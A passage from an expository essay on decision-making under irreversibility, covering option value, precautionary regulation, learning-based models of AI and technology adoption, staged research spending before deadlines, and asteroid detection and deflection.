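A decision-maker who uses the quasi-option value should add the simple option value to it, and release now only if the net present value is larger than the total. In the middle row, the net present value of 40 is less than the total of 70, so it is better to hold. Dixit and Pindyck's value already subtracts what the best now-or-never choice would have earned, so a decision-maker who uses it should wait whenever it is positive.

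Mixing the two rules leads to mistakes. Someone who compared the net present value of 40 with Dixit and Pindyck's 30 would release the organism when holding was better. In the bottom row, the quasi-option value is 50 even though the legislature should release now, so showing that learning has value is not enough to justify waiting.

Traeger also discounts future welfare. In one of his examples, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Waiting to learn the return is better than investing immediately only if the decision-maker values a unit of welfare in the next period at more than two-thirds of a unit now. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the news must arrive within about eight years for waiting to be better.

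### Sunstein's principle and irreversibility on both sides

Sunstein turned the theory into a proposal for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, when a harm would be irreversible and regulators are unsure of its size, timing or likelihood, they should pay extra, an "irreversibility premium", to keep the ability to prevent it. In the organism example, the legislature should pay at most the quasi-option value of 50.

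The law already contains similar ideas. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on environment and development, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to discuss any irreversible commitment of resources that a project would involve. The American judge Richard Posner applied the same reasoning to climate change, arguing that modest cuts in emissions now would create an option to slow warming more cheaply later.

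Sunstein himself raised several difficulties with the principle. One is that nearly every act is irreversible in some sense, so the principle also needs a test of seriousness. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but it does not justify special precautions.

A more damaging objection is that the precaution may also be irreversible. Money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, and the cuts may push countries towards nuclear power, which carries irreversible risks of its own. Sunstein accepted that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". He still favoured larger cuts in emissions, because he judged that warming would cause greater irreversible losses than preventing it would.

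In the restriction example, with a possible harm of 140, learning first was better than restricting now if a late restriction would prevent more than 57 per cent of the harm. This assumed that none of the 60 spent on an early restriction could be recovered. If lifting the restriction recovered half the cost when the technology proved safe, restricting first would cost 60 − 0.5 × 30 = 45. Learning first would then be better only if late action prevented more than 79 per cent of the harm. A regulator who knows only that the harm is irreversible cannot say which order is better, because that depends on how much of the harm late action would prevent and how much of the restriction's cost could be recovered.

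Sunstein thought that people who call the loss of a species irreversible often mean that a species is unique and that no sum of money is equivalent to it. This concern would apply even if everybody knew exactly what the loss involved and had nothing left to learn, so quasi-option value does not measure it. Sunstein did not think the concern pointed to any particular policy.

### Options that nobody may use

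An option is worth keeping open only if someone will be able and willing to use it. Schubert and Garfinkel argued that people tend to understand hard-to-reverse steps least, because a group that had already taken such a step would usually still be living with the result. This is a reason to spend more on research before taking one.

They added that holding back may not last. If a group gets repeated chances to take an irreversible step, and the probability of taking it never falls below some minimum above zero, the group will almost certainly take it eventually. A 2 per cent chance each year becomes a 64 per cent chance over 50 years. The problem is worse if any one of several parties can act alone, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call the *unilateralist's curse*. If ten companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing the organism during the first period, there is a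 40 per cent chance that at least one will. This reduces the value of the legislature's decision to hold from 50 to about 30.

MichaelA raised the opposite risk, that the chance to act will disappear during the delay. He thought that people usually know more later, but that the action usually becomes less valuable in the meantime. Waiting is therefore justified only if the gain in knowledge outweighs the loss in value.

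Both problems arise in the earlier argument that humanity should reduce the risk of extinction to keep its options open. On this view, even people who are unsure whether the long-term future will contain more good than bad should want humanity to survive, because later generations can change course. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people in the worst futures would probably lack the power or the will to do so. The post focuses mainly on *s-risks*, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. A society able to reflect carefully and act together to end such suffering would probably not have let things get so bad.

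Suppose there is an even chance of a future worth −120 unless its inhabitants stop what is going wrong. If they were certain to stop it, the option would be worth 0.5 × 120 = 60. If they had a 5 per cent chance of stopping it, the option would be worth 3. How likely people are to change course in good futures makes no difference, because they would not need to. Averaging the chance of changing course over all futures would therefore exaggerate the option's value.

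The post recommends also putting effort into improving the future that survivors would have. It does not conclude that anyone should make extinction more likely. Lukas Gloor, whom it quotes, agreed that the simple argument is too strong but thought that option value still makes preventing extinction a good deal more important, partly because later generations may discover new considerations. One commenter added that the argument works best when the person keeping the option open is the one who will use it. Humanity as a whole may make choices that the person who preserved its options would have rejected.

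## Learning by waiting and learning by scaling up

Fisher and Hanemann assume that information arrives whatever the decision-maker does. This is true of asteroids, since a telescope survey doesn't make an impact more likely, but only partly true of a technology. Tests on a simulated grid can find some faults in grid agents, but if a fault appears only when thousands of agents react to one another, engineers may not see it until companies have installed that many.

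*Learning by waiting* means gaining information as time passes, without expanding the risky activity. *Learning by scaling up*, which economists call learning by doing, means gaining information by expanding that activity. The case for holding a technology back is weaker if people can learn only by scaling up, because holding it back also delays the evidence.

### When time brings the evidence

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have harmful uses. If it does, a disaster reveals them at a random date, and every sector using the technology suffers damage from then on unless it can switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities.

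Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet, and λ the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming. Each quiet year lowers μ:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

The rate λ is the same whether every sector uses the technology or none does, so all the learning comes from waiting. With η for the chance that a sector cannot switch back, the sector should adopt the technology when

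this year's gain from switching > μ × λ × η × (discounted loss from being unable to switch back)

As μ falls and the technology improves, more sectors pass this test, beginning with those that would suffer the least damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ starts at 20 per cent, a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. Putting their figures into their formula gives this path:

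| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Sectors using a technology that grows 2.6% a year | Sectors using one that grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is slow at first and speeds up once a disaster looks unlikely. If the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces, a faster-growing technology should take longer to spread. Its potential damage also grows faster, and a few years' delay loses only a small part of its benefits because most of them lie far in the future. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

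Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough, so restriction comes first in those sectors alone. They defend the assumption that learning doesn't depend on use by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. In their conclusion, they concede that early adoption might increase the risk or people's knowledge of it.

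### When use brings the evidence

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much that assumption matters. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so using it in half the economy gives a 50 per cent chance. He compares this with "lab learning", in which the chance of discovering the harm is the same however many people use the technology.

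Suppose using the technology everywhere is worth 1 per period if it is safe and −3 if it is harmful. Without any learning, people should use it if the probability of harm is below 25 per cent. The table shows how much of the economy should use it in the first period, ignoring discounting and assuming that a laboratory would detect the harm half the time if the technology is harmful.

| How people learn | Can they stop using it? | Best use if harm is 20% likely | Best use if harm is 27% likely |
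|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| By scaling up | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By scaling up | No | 67% | 45% |
| By waiting | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| By waiting | No | 0% | 0% |

At 27 per cent, using the technology everywhere loses 0.08 on average in the first period. But it also reveals whether the technology is safe, and there is a 73 per cent chance of a second period worth 1. If people can stop, the experiment is well worth making. In this example it remains so up to a probability of 40 per cent. (Gans's January 2024 manuscript gives a higher limit because of a sign error in the formula.)

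If people cannot stop using the technology, the same experiment has an expected value of −0.16, because a harmful technology would keep doing damage in the second period. A partial roll-out is then best. Learning by scaling up is therefore a reason to adopt faster when adoption is reversible. It leads optimists to slow down when adoption is irreversible, and may then lead mild pessimists to try the technology on a limited scale. Learning by waiting is never a reason to adopt faster in this model, and it gives optimists a reason to delay when adoption is irreversible.

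The kind of learning available depends on the harm. Gans argues that laboratory tests work well for products that behave there as they will in the world, as drugs and building materials mostly do. Such tests work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once everybody uses it.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a revision of a paper they first circulated in 2023, also assume that learning requires users, but it may not require many. A developer can release an AI system to n test users, and the chance of learning about its harms is

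(n/κ)^α, for n below κ, with α less than 1

where κ is the number of users that makes learning certain. If α is 0.5, a test with 1 per cent of κ has a 10 per cent chance of being informative. If α is 0.1, the same small test has a 63 per cent chance. When uncertainty about the harm is low, the best policy is to release the system to everybody. When it is high, the regulator should require a limited test and then decide whether to allow a full release or withdraw the system. As an example of such a test, Guerreiro and colleagues cite the AI company Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

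They prefer this procedure to a tax on harm because developers may be more optimistic than society. A developer who thinks harm is unlikely expects to pay little tax and so releases too much. The regulator could correct for this if it knew what each developer believed, but developers would have a reason to misreport their beliefs. The procedure assumes that the regulator can withdraw the system after the test and that the harm will show up among a few users. If a fault appears only when agents run half the grid, a test on 1 per cent of it will miss the fault.

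### What the regulator cannot see

Developers usually know more about their technology than regulators do. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a developer that learns privately as it advances an irreversible technology, and a regulator that doesn't know what the developer might learn or how quickly. The policy with the best worst-case result is a fixed fee, no further tax on development up to a quota, and a complete stop at the quota.

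The developer can stop early if it gets bad news. Because it wants more development than society does, news bad enough to stop it would also make the regulator want to stop. The quota guards against "weak optimism", where the developer is just hopeful enough to continue but a regulator with the same information would not be. This is likely when the harms are rare and enormous, because every stretch without a disaster makes the technology look safer. Under a tax with no quota, the worst-case loss can be unlimited. The best policy in this model is therefore to allow free development up to a fixed level and none after that, unless the regulator learns enough to move the quota.

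### Speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. A technology has a level, such as the share of the grid that agents run, which can rise but never fall. People learn more as the level rises and as time passes, and some side effects may become visible only when the level is high enough and enough time has passed. Higher levels bring society larger gains if the technology is good and larger losses if it is bad. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator and either bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain.

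Their proposed policy is an *adaptive speed limit*. In each period, the regulator caps the level, and the developer pays nothing for going up to the cap. The regulator finds the cap by working out what it would do if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information. The cap moves as that information changes.

Suppose the grid agents have a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and the regulator is planning for the next two years. A pilot on a tenth of the grid is worth 1 a year if the agents are safe and −4 if they are dangerous. Installing them everywhere is worth 10 a year if they are safe and −200 if they are dangerous, because a failure of the whole grid would leave no working part from which to restart it. If the agents are dangerous, the pilot has a 50 per cent chance of revealing this immediately, and a year-long laboratory study has an 80 per cent chance of revealing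 it. Neither gives false alarms. Nobody can remove the agents once they are installed.

| Time | Evidence | Probability of danger | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year 1 | None | 10% | 10% of the grid |
| Later in year 1 | Clean pilot | 5.3% | 10% of the grid |
| Year 2 | Clean pilot and clean study | 1.1% | 100% of the grid |
| Year 2 | Danger found by either | 100% | 10% of the grid |

This path has an expected value of 7.1. Installing nothing until the study's results are in gives 7.0, and installing agents everywhere as soon as the pilot looks clean gives −2.4. The regulator should go from 10 to 100 per cent only when the probability of danger is below about 4.4 per cent, so a clean pilot isn't enough by itself.

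*Robust* means that the policy gives the best guaranteed result whatever the developer learns and however it weighs gains and harms, provided the developer is at least as willing to take risks as society. Suppose the developer bears only a fifth of the harm. After a clean pilot it wants to install agents everywhere, but the cap prevents this. If its engineers then discover a danger that the study misses, it would lose 40 a year from full installation, so it chooses to stay at 10 per cent. Society avoids the loss of 200 even though the regulator never learned of the danger.

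The speed limit therefore guarantees an expected value of at least 7.1. No policy can guarantee more, because the developer might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The guarantee depends on the regulator's estimates. If the true chance of danger is 40 per cent, a cap based on an estimate of 10 per cent may be far too loose. Even if the estimates are right, dangerous agents in this example have a 1 per cent chance of ending up running the whole grid.

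### Why the regulator would keep to the cap

A policy is *time-consistent* if the regulator would never prefer to replace the rest of it partway through. More exactly, there is no replacement at any point that does at least as well against every possible developer and better against some. The speed limit is time-consistent because the cap at each date is already the level the regulator would choose for itself given what it knows then.

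Other policies are also robust, but they must include the same cap and not penalise the developer for going up to it. They can differ from the speed limit only by paying the developer to reach that cap. Suppose the regulator promised the developer 50 for installing agents everywhere in year 2. A developer that had privately discovered the danger would still go ahead, because the payment would exceed its loss of 40 from the harm. In year 2, the regulator would do better to cancel the payment, since a developer with bad news would then stop. A developer that expected this would not believe the promise.

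Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that removing every payment of this kind leaves only the speed limit. Their proof works backwards from the last period and applies when the technology has a finite number of levels. It shows that the regulator needs no law or treaty to bind its later decisions, as long as its aims stay the same. A government that changes its aims or gives in to lobbying may still raise the cap.

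### Time to fix the danger

Delay can also reduce the danger itself. In an extension of the model, Koh and Sanguanmoo let a bad technology turn into a good one over time, as researchers find technical fixes or governments build the institutions to manage it. They assume that this change happens no faster, and perhaps more slowly, at higher levels of the technology. With the cap recalculated to allow for it, the speed limit is still the only policy that is both robust and time-consistent.

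Suppose there is no laboratory study of the grid agents, but engineers have an even chance of fixing any danger during the pilot year. After a clean pilot, the probability of danger falls from 5.3 to 2.6 per cent by the end of the year. This is below the 4.4 per cent threshold, so the regulator can raise the cap to 100 per cent even though nobody has learned anything more about the original danger. If nobody is working on a fix, the year of delay achieves nothing.

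### Enforcement and competition

The speed limit requires a penalty severe enough that no developer would choose to incur it, because a sufficiently optimistic developer may accept an ordinary fine in order to go faster. The regulator must also be able to measure the technology's level. It can count installed grid agents, but measuring the capabilities of a system that a company is still developing in private would be much harder. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor and enforce them.

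The model also has only one developer. If five companies each had permission to cover 10 per cent of the grid, half the grid would depend on agents, so the regulator would have to cap the total and divide it between them. Competition also weakens the voluntary caution that makes the policy robust. A single developer that holds back after a worrying result loses some profit while it investigates, but one with rivals may lose the market, so it has more reason to ignore the result. Each company would also prefer the others to run the risky pilots. Finally, a national regulator cannot cap companies abroad.

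### Harm that leaves nobody to learn

Learning by scaling up works when people can see a harm while there is still time to respond. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the disaster itself reveals the harm, society survives it, and the sectors that can switch back to the old technology do so. Acemoglu and Lensman took the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, about 10 per cent, and doubled it to allow for lesser misuses, which gave them a starting probability of 20 per cent. But nobody could switch back after human extinction, so their adoption path of 40 to 60 years cannot serve as a timetable for a technology that might cause it.

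Nobody can learn from experiencing an extinction-level harm, because nobody would be left to act on the lesson. Survival provides some evidence that a technology is safe, but getting that evidence means risking extinction. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous, and a dangerous one has a 5 per cent chance of killing everybody in each year of use. After ten years of use, survivors could lower their estimate of the probability that it is dangerous from 20 to 13 per cent. Humanity would have taken an 8 per cent chance of extinction to get that evidence.

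Even this modest reassurance depends on the danger being present from the start. If the danger begins only above some level of capability, years without harm below that level are no evidence about what happens above it. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in 2026 that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. That inference is reasonable for harms that would have shown up on a small scale first, but for a danger with a threshold it comes close to the growing optimism they had warned about in 2024.

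Evidence about such a danger has to come before the harm itself, from sources such as laboratory tests (including evaluations of AI systems), theory, or smaller failures with the same cause. A cap that rises after every year without a catastrophe is safe only if one of these sources would give a warning before the cap reaches the level at which the catastrophe becomes possible.

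## Dividing spending into stages before a deadline

Gathering evidence before harm occurs usually costs money, but a funder rarely has to pay for all of it at once. A cheap initial study may rule out most suspected dangers, leaving only a few that need expensive studies. The savings can justify starting a programme that nobody would fund if they had to commit all the money upfront, provided the stages finish in time to prevent the harm.

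### Paying for one stage at a time

In Roberts and Weitzman's model, a funder pays for one stage, observes the result, and then either pays for the next stage or abandons the project. Money already spent can't be recovered, so the only costs relevant to each decision are those that remain. The project yields its benefit only if the funder completes every stage.

Suppose a government suspects a threat. A survey costs 10, a close study costs 40 and the full measure costs 400. In 5 per cent of cases the survey finds something that needs a close study, and in 20 per cent of those cases the study confirms the threat. The government therefore has a 5 per cent chance of paying for the study and a 1 per cent chance of paying for the full measure. Its expected spending is

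10 + 0.05 × 40 + 0.01 × 400 = 10 + 2 + 4 = 16

Committing to all three stages at the start would cost 450. If the threat has a 1 per cent chance of being real, and the full measure would avoid a loss of 10,000, the expected benefit is 100. On average, the programme loses 350 if the government commits to all three stages at the start and gains 84 if the government pays in stages.

This assumes that the survey and the study never miss a real threat. It also assumes that they leave no false alarms at the end, since the share of cases that reach the full measure, 1 per cent, is the same as the share that are real.

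Roberts and Weitzman find the best policy by working backwards from the last stage:

| Stage | Cost | Chance of reaching it | Chance the threat is real by then | Value of going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 10 | 100% | 1% | 0.05 × 1,880 − 10 = 84 |
| Close study | 40 | 5% | 20% | 0.2 × 9,600 − 40 = 1,880 |
| Full measure | 400 | 1% | 100% | 10,000 − 400 = 9,600 |

If the survey and the study together caught only 64 per cent of real threats, the staged programme would still gain 48 at the same expected spending. But if the avoidable loss were 100,000, committing everything at once would gain 550, and the staged programme would do better only if it caught at least 57 per cent of threats.

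Roberts and Weitzman showed that a funder who can choose the order of the stages should begin with those that give the most information for their cost. If the government ran the 40-unit study before the survey, and the study still ruled out 80 per cent of cases and the survey 95 per cent of the rest, expected spending would rise from 16 to 46 units.

### When to stop

Results are often less clear than this, and each one only moves an estimate up or down. For such projects, let C be the expected cost of all the remaining stages, μ the current estimate of the benefit at the end, before those costs, and σ the standard deviation of that estimate, a measure of how uncertain it is. Roberts and Weitzman proved that the funder should continue if

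C ≤ E[Y given Y ≥ μ]

where Y is normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The proof assumes that the funder can stop at any moment and that the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost.

If the remaining cost is 100 and the benefit is certain, the benefit must be at least 100 to justify continuing. If the benefit is uncertain, the required estimate falls to 79 with a standard deviation of 50 and to 30 with a standard deviation of 100. If the standard deviation is above about 125, the funder should continue even if the estimated benefit is slightly negative, just as an oil company may pay to test a field that looks unprofitable.

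The same rule can require stopping a programme even when nothing has gone wrong. Weitzman and colleagues calculated that a $10 billion programme to develop liquid fuel from coal was worth starting even if the fuel was expected to cost up to $11 a barrel more than oil. That limit fell steadily to zero as the programme spent its money, because less uncertainty remained and the fuel was therefore less likely to turn out cheaper than expected. They therefore recommended dropping the programme if expectations stayed the same for some time. A research programme on a suspected danger should be judged the same way if its results keep being inconclusive.

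They also suspected that three or four chances to stop would give nearly all the benefit of continuous review. When they allowed only one decision, at the end of the programme, the extra cost they could accept at the start fell by more than half.

Bans don't fit this model exactly, since a legislature can ban a technology without completing any research. Roberts and Weitzman call a decision of this kind a two-sided project, meaning that at every stage the decision-maker can take the final step, abandon it or keep studying. The best policy is to study until one of the two final choices is better than the other by a large enough margin. Their example is a planner choosing between a coal and a nuclear power station.

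### The latest safe decision date

Weitzman and colleagues described their model as essentially timeless, because it leaves out when to begin and how fast to go. A programme against a threat has to add a deadline:

latest safe decision date = date of harm − lead time − political delay

Political delay is the time officials take to agree to act after the evidence meets the trigger. If the harm is 20 years away, the lead time is eight years and the political delay is three, the evidence must be ready within nine years. A four-year survey followed by a six-year study would finish a year late.

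Acting late may still prevent some of the harm. In the base example, where the prior probability of danger was 20 per cent, banning the technology immediately cost 150 and studying it first cost 76. As in the earlier restriction example, let s be the share of the loss that a late ban still prevents. The expected cost of studying first then has these parts:

cost of banning after an alarm = 0.24 × 150 = 36

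loss that the late ban fails to prevent = 0.16 × 1,000 × (1 − s) = 160 − 160s

loss from dangers the study misses = 0.04 × 1,000 = 40

total = 236 − 160s

This is below 150 only if s is above 86/160, so studying first beats acting now only if late action keeps more than about 54 per cent of its effectiveness. If each year of delay removed five percentage points, the study and the delay after it could take nine years in total, but not ten.

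The same calculation shows how long it is worth waiting for a better study. Suppose the original study would lead to a ban after two years, when a ban is still 90 per cent effective, giving an expected cost of 92. With a perfect study, the expected cost would be 230 − 200s, where s is the effectiveness of a ban when that study leads to one. This is below 92 only if s is above 69 per cent, so the perfect study would have to lead to a ban within about six years.

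### Preparing while the research runs

A government can shorten the lead time for a ban or deflection mission by starting work before it knows whether it will need one. While scientists study the technology, officials can draft the ban and plan how companies would remove what they have installed. Engineers can design a spacecraft while astronomers are still measuring an object's orbit. If the government then decides to go ahead, it has less work left to do.

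In the base example, suppose a ban after the study would be 50 per cent effective without preparation and 80 per cent effective with it. Preparation reduces the expected cost of studying first from 156 to 108, so it is worth up to 48. If preparation costs less than 42, it also makes studying first better than banning now. The government will waste the money in the 76 per cent of cases where the study raises no alarm.

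Preparing from the beginning is usually a mistake. Suppose that design work accounts for 100 of the 400 units that the full measure costs in the staged programme. Doing the design during the close study raises expected spending from 16 to 20, which is worthwhile if the time saved makes the full measure at least four percentage points more effective. Doing it during the survey raises expected spending to 115, more than the programme's expected benefit of 100, because 95 per cent of the suspected threats will soon drop out.

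### Which work gains from being early

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, considered the same problem for work that will take decades. He argued that direct research on a particular danger is usually more valuable when done later, because people understand a threat better when it is close, an effect he called "nearsightedness". Someone who spends ten years on one danger may discover that another was worse, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it plausible that such research could be less than a tenth as valuable if done early.

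Other work is more valuable when done early. One kind is what Ord called "course setting", or finding out where effort should go. A correction made now improves every later year. Training people and improving an organisation also have lasting benefits. Raising money or recruiting can multiply the work available later, and Ord suggested that an hour of early movement building could produce a hundred hours of later work.

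Ord's last reason for starting early was "serial depth". Some tasks have many steps that must be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding people near the deadline cannot make up for a late start. He was least certain about this reason because the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. But for a spacecraft or a new regulatory agency, these steps may take up much of the lead time.

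Ord made an exception for early research that shows whether a danger is credible, because it helps guide later work. The survey in the staged programme is research of this kind, so his argument supports funding that first stage early. It also gives a reason besides cost to delay design work until the survey has found something.

### When nobody knows the deadline

Uncertainty about the date strengthens the case for early work. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that if a danger comes late, many other people will have time to work on it, but if it comes soon, only people working now can help. Extra work usually achieves less when more has already been done, so it is worth more if the deadline is early.

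He applied this to human-level AI, comparing its arrival within 20 years with its arrival in the 50 years after that. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he assumed, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total effort, which makes the value of one more unit proportional to 1 divided by that total. Then:

value of work for the early case / value of work for the late case = (p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

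S stands for soon and L for later. For each case, p is its probability, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work that people will do before its deadline. The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were that the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that people would do 10 times as much work before the later deadline. Together, these estimates made work on the early case about 3.3 times as valuable.

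Cotton-Barratt also tried a second model, in which work attracts more work, so that a 1 per cent increase now is still a 1 per cent increase at the deadline. This removes the early case's special advantage, and work on the late case was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. He expected the truth to lie between the two models. The estimates were also very uncertain. In the first model, combining the lowest answers for each term gives a ratio of about 0.1, and combining the highest gives about 150. The calculation is a good reason not to neglect an unlikely early deadline, but it is not enough to decide how to divide a budget.

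The best division also depends on whether a person can contribute work or money. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a tentative note on efforts to prevent AI takeover from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes that people who can do direct work immediately probably have the most influence if AI research is fully automated within a few years. Funders probably have more influence if automation takes closer to ten years, because new projects cannot absorb tens of billions of dollars quickly.

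A late warning could make it worth holding some money back. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* uses a model with inputs from 2022 that includes a "fire alarm", a warning to funders that artificial general intelligence, AI roughly as capable as people, is about to arrive. An alarm that let funders spend 10 per cent of their money in the last six months improved the result by 36 per cent compared with no alarm. Unexpectedly, having an alarm also raised the best rate of spending before it went off. The benefit depends on last-minute money still buying useful research or influence, which requires people and a plan to be ready.

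Ord doubts that a clear warning will come early enough. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, with an 80 per cent range of three to 100 years away. He expects this uncertainty to last until the transformation is under way, when only the bluntest responses will be possible. He therefore recommends that governments prepare for an early date without abandoning slow projects. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80 per cent of its expected value.

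The base example can include an uncertain deadline in the same way. Suppose a ban after the study would work perfectly if it came in time, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the harm will come first, after the government has already paid for the ban. Then s is 0.8 and studying first costs 108, still less than the 150 for an immediate ban. Banning immediately is better if the chance of being too late exceeds about 46 per cent.

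## Asteroids: from survey to deflection

Planetary defence, the effort to keep asteroids and comets from hitting Earth, already works in stages. Telescopes survey the sky for unknown objects, and astronomers track each one until they can calculate its orbit. If an impact still looks possible, a reconnaissance spacecraft can visit the asteroid to measure its size and mass. The last and most expensive stage is a mission to push the asteroid aside or break it up.

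### The survey

In 1998 NASA set out to find, within ten years, 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. It met that goal a few years late. In 2005 Congress extended the goal to 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres across, by the end of 2020, and NASA missed that date by a wide margin. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* estimates that there are about 25,000 such asteroids and reports that astronomers have found fewer than half.

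The numbers, intervals and damage in this table come from the US National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021). The last column draws on Universe Today and an article from the Darden School of Business.

| Diameter | Estimated number | Average time between impacts | Likely damage | Found so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 200,000 | 1,000 years | Local, like that of the largest nuclear weapon | Almost none |
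| 140 m | 25,000 | 20,000 years | Regional or national | Fewer than half |
| 300–500 m | 5,000 | 100,000 years | Continental, with many millions dead | Almost all of those over 500 m |
| 1 km | 930 | 700,000 years | Global, with hundreds of millions of casualties | Most, but not all |

For the largest asteroids, the survey has mostly done what Sagan and Ostro hoped it would, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about smaller ones. For asteroids of a size that hits Earth once every 20,000 years on average, the chance of an impact is 0.5 per cent per century. If no catalogued asteroid is on course to hit, the uncatalogued ones account for more than half of that chance, or at least 0.25 per cent. Almost every new discovery lowers this figure, but in rare cases astronomers would find an asteroid that needs to be deflected.

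Two new telescopes should speed up the search. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile opened in 2025, but finding asteroids is only one of its tasks. According to the Darden article, continuing to scan for them would cost hundreds of millions of dollars more. NEO Surveyor, a NASA space telescope, will detect the heat that asteroids give off, so it can find dark ones and look closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground. NASA plans to launch it in September 2027 to a point 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, where it will scan the sky for at least five years. It was still in development in October, when NASA (2026) reported on work to finish its sunshade.

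### What the telescopes are worth

In *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection Technologies to Prevent Catastrophic Impacts on Earth*, Asa Palley, who teaches decision analysis at Darden, and four colleagues worked out whether these two telescopes justify their cost. Their decision tree, a diagram that branches at every choice and uncertain event, has more than 200 branches, and they calculated the probability of each branch separately.

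The price put on a human life mattered more than anything else in the model. Palley and his colleagues didn't choose a price. They calculated the one at which each telescope starts to pay:

| Investment | Cost to build and operate | Pays if a life is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin Observatory | $700 million | $1.18 million |
| NEO Surveyor in addition | $800 million | about $3 million |

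Published values of a statistical life range from $45,000 to $18.3 million, and the American road safety agency uses about $14.2 million. At the agency's figure, both telescopes are worth buying even if the model overstates the benefits of NEO Surveyor by a factor of four.

If saving lives were the only benefit, these thresholds would mean that Rubin saves about 590 lives on average and NEO Surveyor about 270 more. The true figures are probably lower, since part of the benefit comes from protecting property and the environment. These averages reflect a small chance of an enormous disaster, and by far the most likely result is that neither telescope ever saves anyone.

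The tree also showed that asteroids of 140 metres or less pose a larger combined threat than those of 500 metres or more, partly because astronomers already know where nearly all the big ones are. But finding a small one helps only if there is time to respond. With less than a year's notice, Palley says, nobody could do much to prevent the impact, and even an evacuation needs substantial warning.

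### What closer study is worth

Once astronomers have found a threatening asteroid, the next question is how much more to learn about it. Coates, Wheeler and Dotson (2025), in *Uncertainty Effects from an Asteroid Risk Assessment Perspective*, examined this for NASA using an imaginary asteroid from a planetary defence exercise. The exercise begins in 2024, and the James Webb Space Telescope and then a flyby spacecraft observe the asteroid. For each state of knowledge, they simulated 25 million impacts, varying the asteroid's properties and how it enters the atmosphere.

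| Information available | Diameter | Radius of serious blast damage | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground telescopes, 2024 | 42–896 m | 0–472 km | 0–6.7 million |
| The same, plus Webb | 48–278 m | 0–252 km | 0–5.1 million |
| Tracking to 2028, without Webb or the flyby | 42–896 m | 0–289 km | 0–6.4 million |
| Tracking to 2028, plus Webb | 48–278 m | 0–180 km | 0–2.0 million |
| Tracking to 2028, plus Webb and the flyby | 141–159 m | 55–141 km | 23,300–1.3 million |

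Coates and colleagues estimated that skipping the flyby would give up 10 to 20 per cent of the possible narrowing in these ranges, and skipping both Webb and the flyby 65 to 75 per cent. The flyby's contribution depends on the order of the observations, so the low figure doesn't by itself show that the flyby is poor value. Webb went first and ruled out the biggest sizes, which the flyby would have done if it had gone first.

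These percentages measure only how much the ranges narrow, not whether that would change a decision. The flyby could well change one, because it alone raises the lower limit above zero, which rules out an impact that affects nobody. Coates and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the percentages and leave open whether a decision-maker in the exercise would have acted differently with the extra information.

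### Triggers for each stage

Space agencies have agreed in advance when to start the later stages. The International Asteroid Warning Network coordinates observers and issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together the agencies that would fly a mission. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*, adopted in 2017, covers warnings and planning. The National Science and Technology Council added U.S. benchmarks for launching spacecraft.

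| Step | Chance of impact | Size | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
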